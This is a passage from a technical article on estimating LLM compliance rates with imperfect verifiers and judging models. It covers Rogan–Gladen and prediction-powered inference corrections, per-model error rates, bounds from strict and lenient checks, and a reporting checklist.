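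Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is better than using labels alone. If the verifier's two error rates are equal and it can score unlimited responses, each error rate must be below about 15% for the correction to be better. With error rates of 5%, the correction is better when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. They tested seven judging models on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None met the condition there, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

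Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with about 40 to 50 labels per comparison. The judges were often little better than chance. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the basic one and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. For some judges, the uncorrected intervals did not contain the true rate in any of 1,000 random splits of the data.

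Rogan–Gladen is most useful when the labels come from a different source. Suppose an evaluator reuses labels from an older model that complied 80% of the time. The lenient check would pass 85.2% of the older model's responses, which is 5.2 points too high. Basic prediction-powered inference would subtract those 5.2 points from the new model's 94.5% pass rate and report 89.3%, although the true compliance rate is 93.5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 93.5%, as long as the check's error rates are the same for both models.

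Both methods need weighted labels if the evaluator oversampled cases where two checks disagree. Prediction-powered inference also needs labels at the same level as the score. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the standard method fails for search results when people label single documents but the score applies to a whole query. The same mismatch arises when people label single constraints but the score covers whole prompts. The simplest remedy is to label every constraint for each sampled response and combine the labels into one verdict.

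### Why each model needs its own error rates

A verifier can rank two models in the wrong order even if it never passes a response that violates a constraint. Suppose model A complies 90% of the time, but its formatting causes the verifier to fail 15% of its compliant responses. Model B complies 85% of the time, and the verifier fails only 2% of its compliant responses. The reported compliance rates are then 76.5% for A and 83.3% for B.

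| Model | True rate | False fails | Observed rate | Corrected with its own error rate | Corrected with A's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 15% | 76.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| B | 85.0% | 2% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 98.0% |

B's observed rate is 6.8 points higher than A's, but its true rate is 5 points lower. Using A's error rate for both models increases B's apparent lead to 8 points.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the size of this mistake. Let δ be the difference between B's observed rate and the rate B would have had with A's error rates. The error in B's corrected rate is δ/J, where J is calculated from A's error rates. In the example, δ is 11.05 points and J is 0.85, so the error is 13 points. J is below 1 for any imperfect verifier, so correcting with another model's error rates always enlarges the part of the error caused by the difference between the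 models.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a reversal of this kind. Two judging models marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
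|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The first two methods put the models in the wrong order, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the interval with Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8. Prediction-powered inference gave the right order but overstated the lead. The judges were too poor to give reliable estimates. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

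On mathematics questions, where the judges did better, the two models were 0.3 points apart. Qwen led by about 4 points in the uncorrected estimates, and correcting them with shared error rates increased that lead to 8.9 and 5.7 points. Fiedler found no clear difference between the judges' J values for the two models on these questions. When models are that close, even a difference in J too small to detect can create a false lead.

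Developers face this problem whenever they compare a new version of a system with the old one. Li used three judging models to compare 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with the benchmark's tests as the reference. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the difference between the judge's error rates on the two versions had a detectable effect. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version increased the comparison's error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

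The judges also accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent on the same tasks showed the same pattern. An evaluator who assumes constant error rates may therefore overestimate how much a new version has improved.

On a set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. As with final-state and log checks, whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the agents had to follow that procedure.

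Some evaluators monitor a judge by periodically having it rescore a fixed set of labelled responses. This shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether it makes new mistakes on a new model's responses, because the set doesn't include that model's responses.

Error rates can differ between prompts as well as models. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then followed up with six prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. It agreed with a separate rating model on 92.4% of 288 responses, but the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. Each prompt had only 48 responses, and a statistical test didn't rule out equal rates.

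A larger comparison on 300 matched cases gave stronger evidence. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the share of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points using the scorer's verdicts, but by only 2.3 points using the rating model's (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8). The scorer's errors could account for most of the apparent effect, although the rating model is a language model and also makes mistakes.

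Crayton also tried to correct another comparison with separate error rates for each prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, too wide to be useful. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between false-fail rates of around 20 to 30% takes about 292 compliant responses per prompt. Finding no difference between two models' error rates in a few dozen labels is therefore weak evidence that the rates are equal.

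The measured error rates also depend on which responses are labeled. Crayton deliberately included many difficult cases in one audit, and the scorer agreed with the rating model on only 80% of responses. Such a sample is useful for finding faults, but its error rates are unsuitable for correcting a score on ordinary responses.

When the budget for labels is small, an evaluator can have people label both models' responses to the same prompts and compare the labels directly. Li found that adding a judge's verdicts to such a comparison, with 80 labelled tasks, narrowed the interval by only 5%.

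### When two scores bound the true rate

An evaluator who can't measure the error rates well may prefer to report a range. A strict score is a lower bound on the true rate if the strict check gives no false passes, because every response it passes complies. A lenient score is an upper bound if the lenient check gives no false fails. If all we know is that one check is stricter than the other, the true rate may fall outside the range.

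In the worked example, the strict check reported 82.3% compliance and the lenient check 94.5%, and the true rate of 93.5% lay between them. The true rate won't always lie between the two reported rates, because each check wrongly passes some responses and wrongly fails others. For a model that complies 99% of the time, the checks would report 87.1% and 98.3%, both below the true rate.

Real pairs of checks can fail in the same way. In the earlier MATH-500 comparison, the rule-based checker gave no false passes, so its score was a lower bound. But the judging model also rejected correct answers, so its score wasn't an upper bound. For a model that solves 90% of the problems, the judging model's score is even lower than the rule-based checker's.

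A small sample labelled by people can make a bound more trustworthy. Suppose the strict check passes 82.3% of responses, and people find no violations in 100 randomly chosen passes. With 95% confidence, at most about 3% of all passes are wrong, so at least 0.97 × 82.3% ≈ 79.8% of the responses comply. For an upper bound, people label a sample of the lenient check's fails. If 5.5% of responses fail and, based on the sample, up to a fifth of those fails could be mistaken, the upper bound rises from 94.5% to 95.6%.

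The same ranges can help rank models. If model A's range is 76% to 92% and model B's is 83% to 86%, either model could be better. B is certain to be ahead only if its lower bound is above A's upper bound.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a reporting protocol for studies that train models against verifiers. Much of it also applies to a compliance rate. The following checklist adapts it and adds some points from the studies of judge error:

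1. **The constraint.** Publish the exact prompt and the written rules for borderline cases.
2. **The verifier.** Give its name, version, settings and method of extracting answers. For a judging model, include the full instruction. Xin recommends naming the supporting software as well, because Math-Verify can behave differently with another version of the library it uses to read formulas.
3. **The tolerance.** State it, and state whether you fixed it before seeing the results.
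4. **The unit.** Specify whether the rate counts responses or constraints and whether it gives partial credit. Give the number of constraints per prompt, a breakdown by type of constraint, and the score of a model that never received the instruction.
5. **Missing verdicts.** Report coverage, and explain how the rate treats responses without a verdict.
6. **Error rates.** Give false passes and false fails separately for each model, with confidence intervals. State how many responses people labelled, how you chose them and how often the labellers disagreed. Test a judging model on empty and meaningless responses too.
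7. **Training.** If a model trained against a verifier, name that verifier too, and give error rates from the start and end of training.
8. **The rate.** Report the observed rate and any corrected rate, and name the method. Fiedler recommends stating which sources of uncertainty the interval covers, since many intervals leave out the uncertainty in the error rates.
9. **Comparisons.** Give an interval for the difference between two models, and report each model's J. If J is low or differs between the models, make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
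10. **The data.** Release the responses, verdicts, labels and code where privacy allows, so that other people can rescore the responses with a different tolerance.
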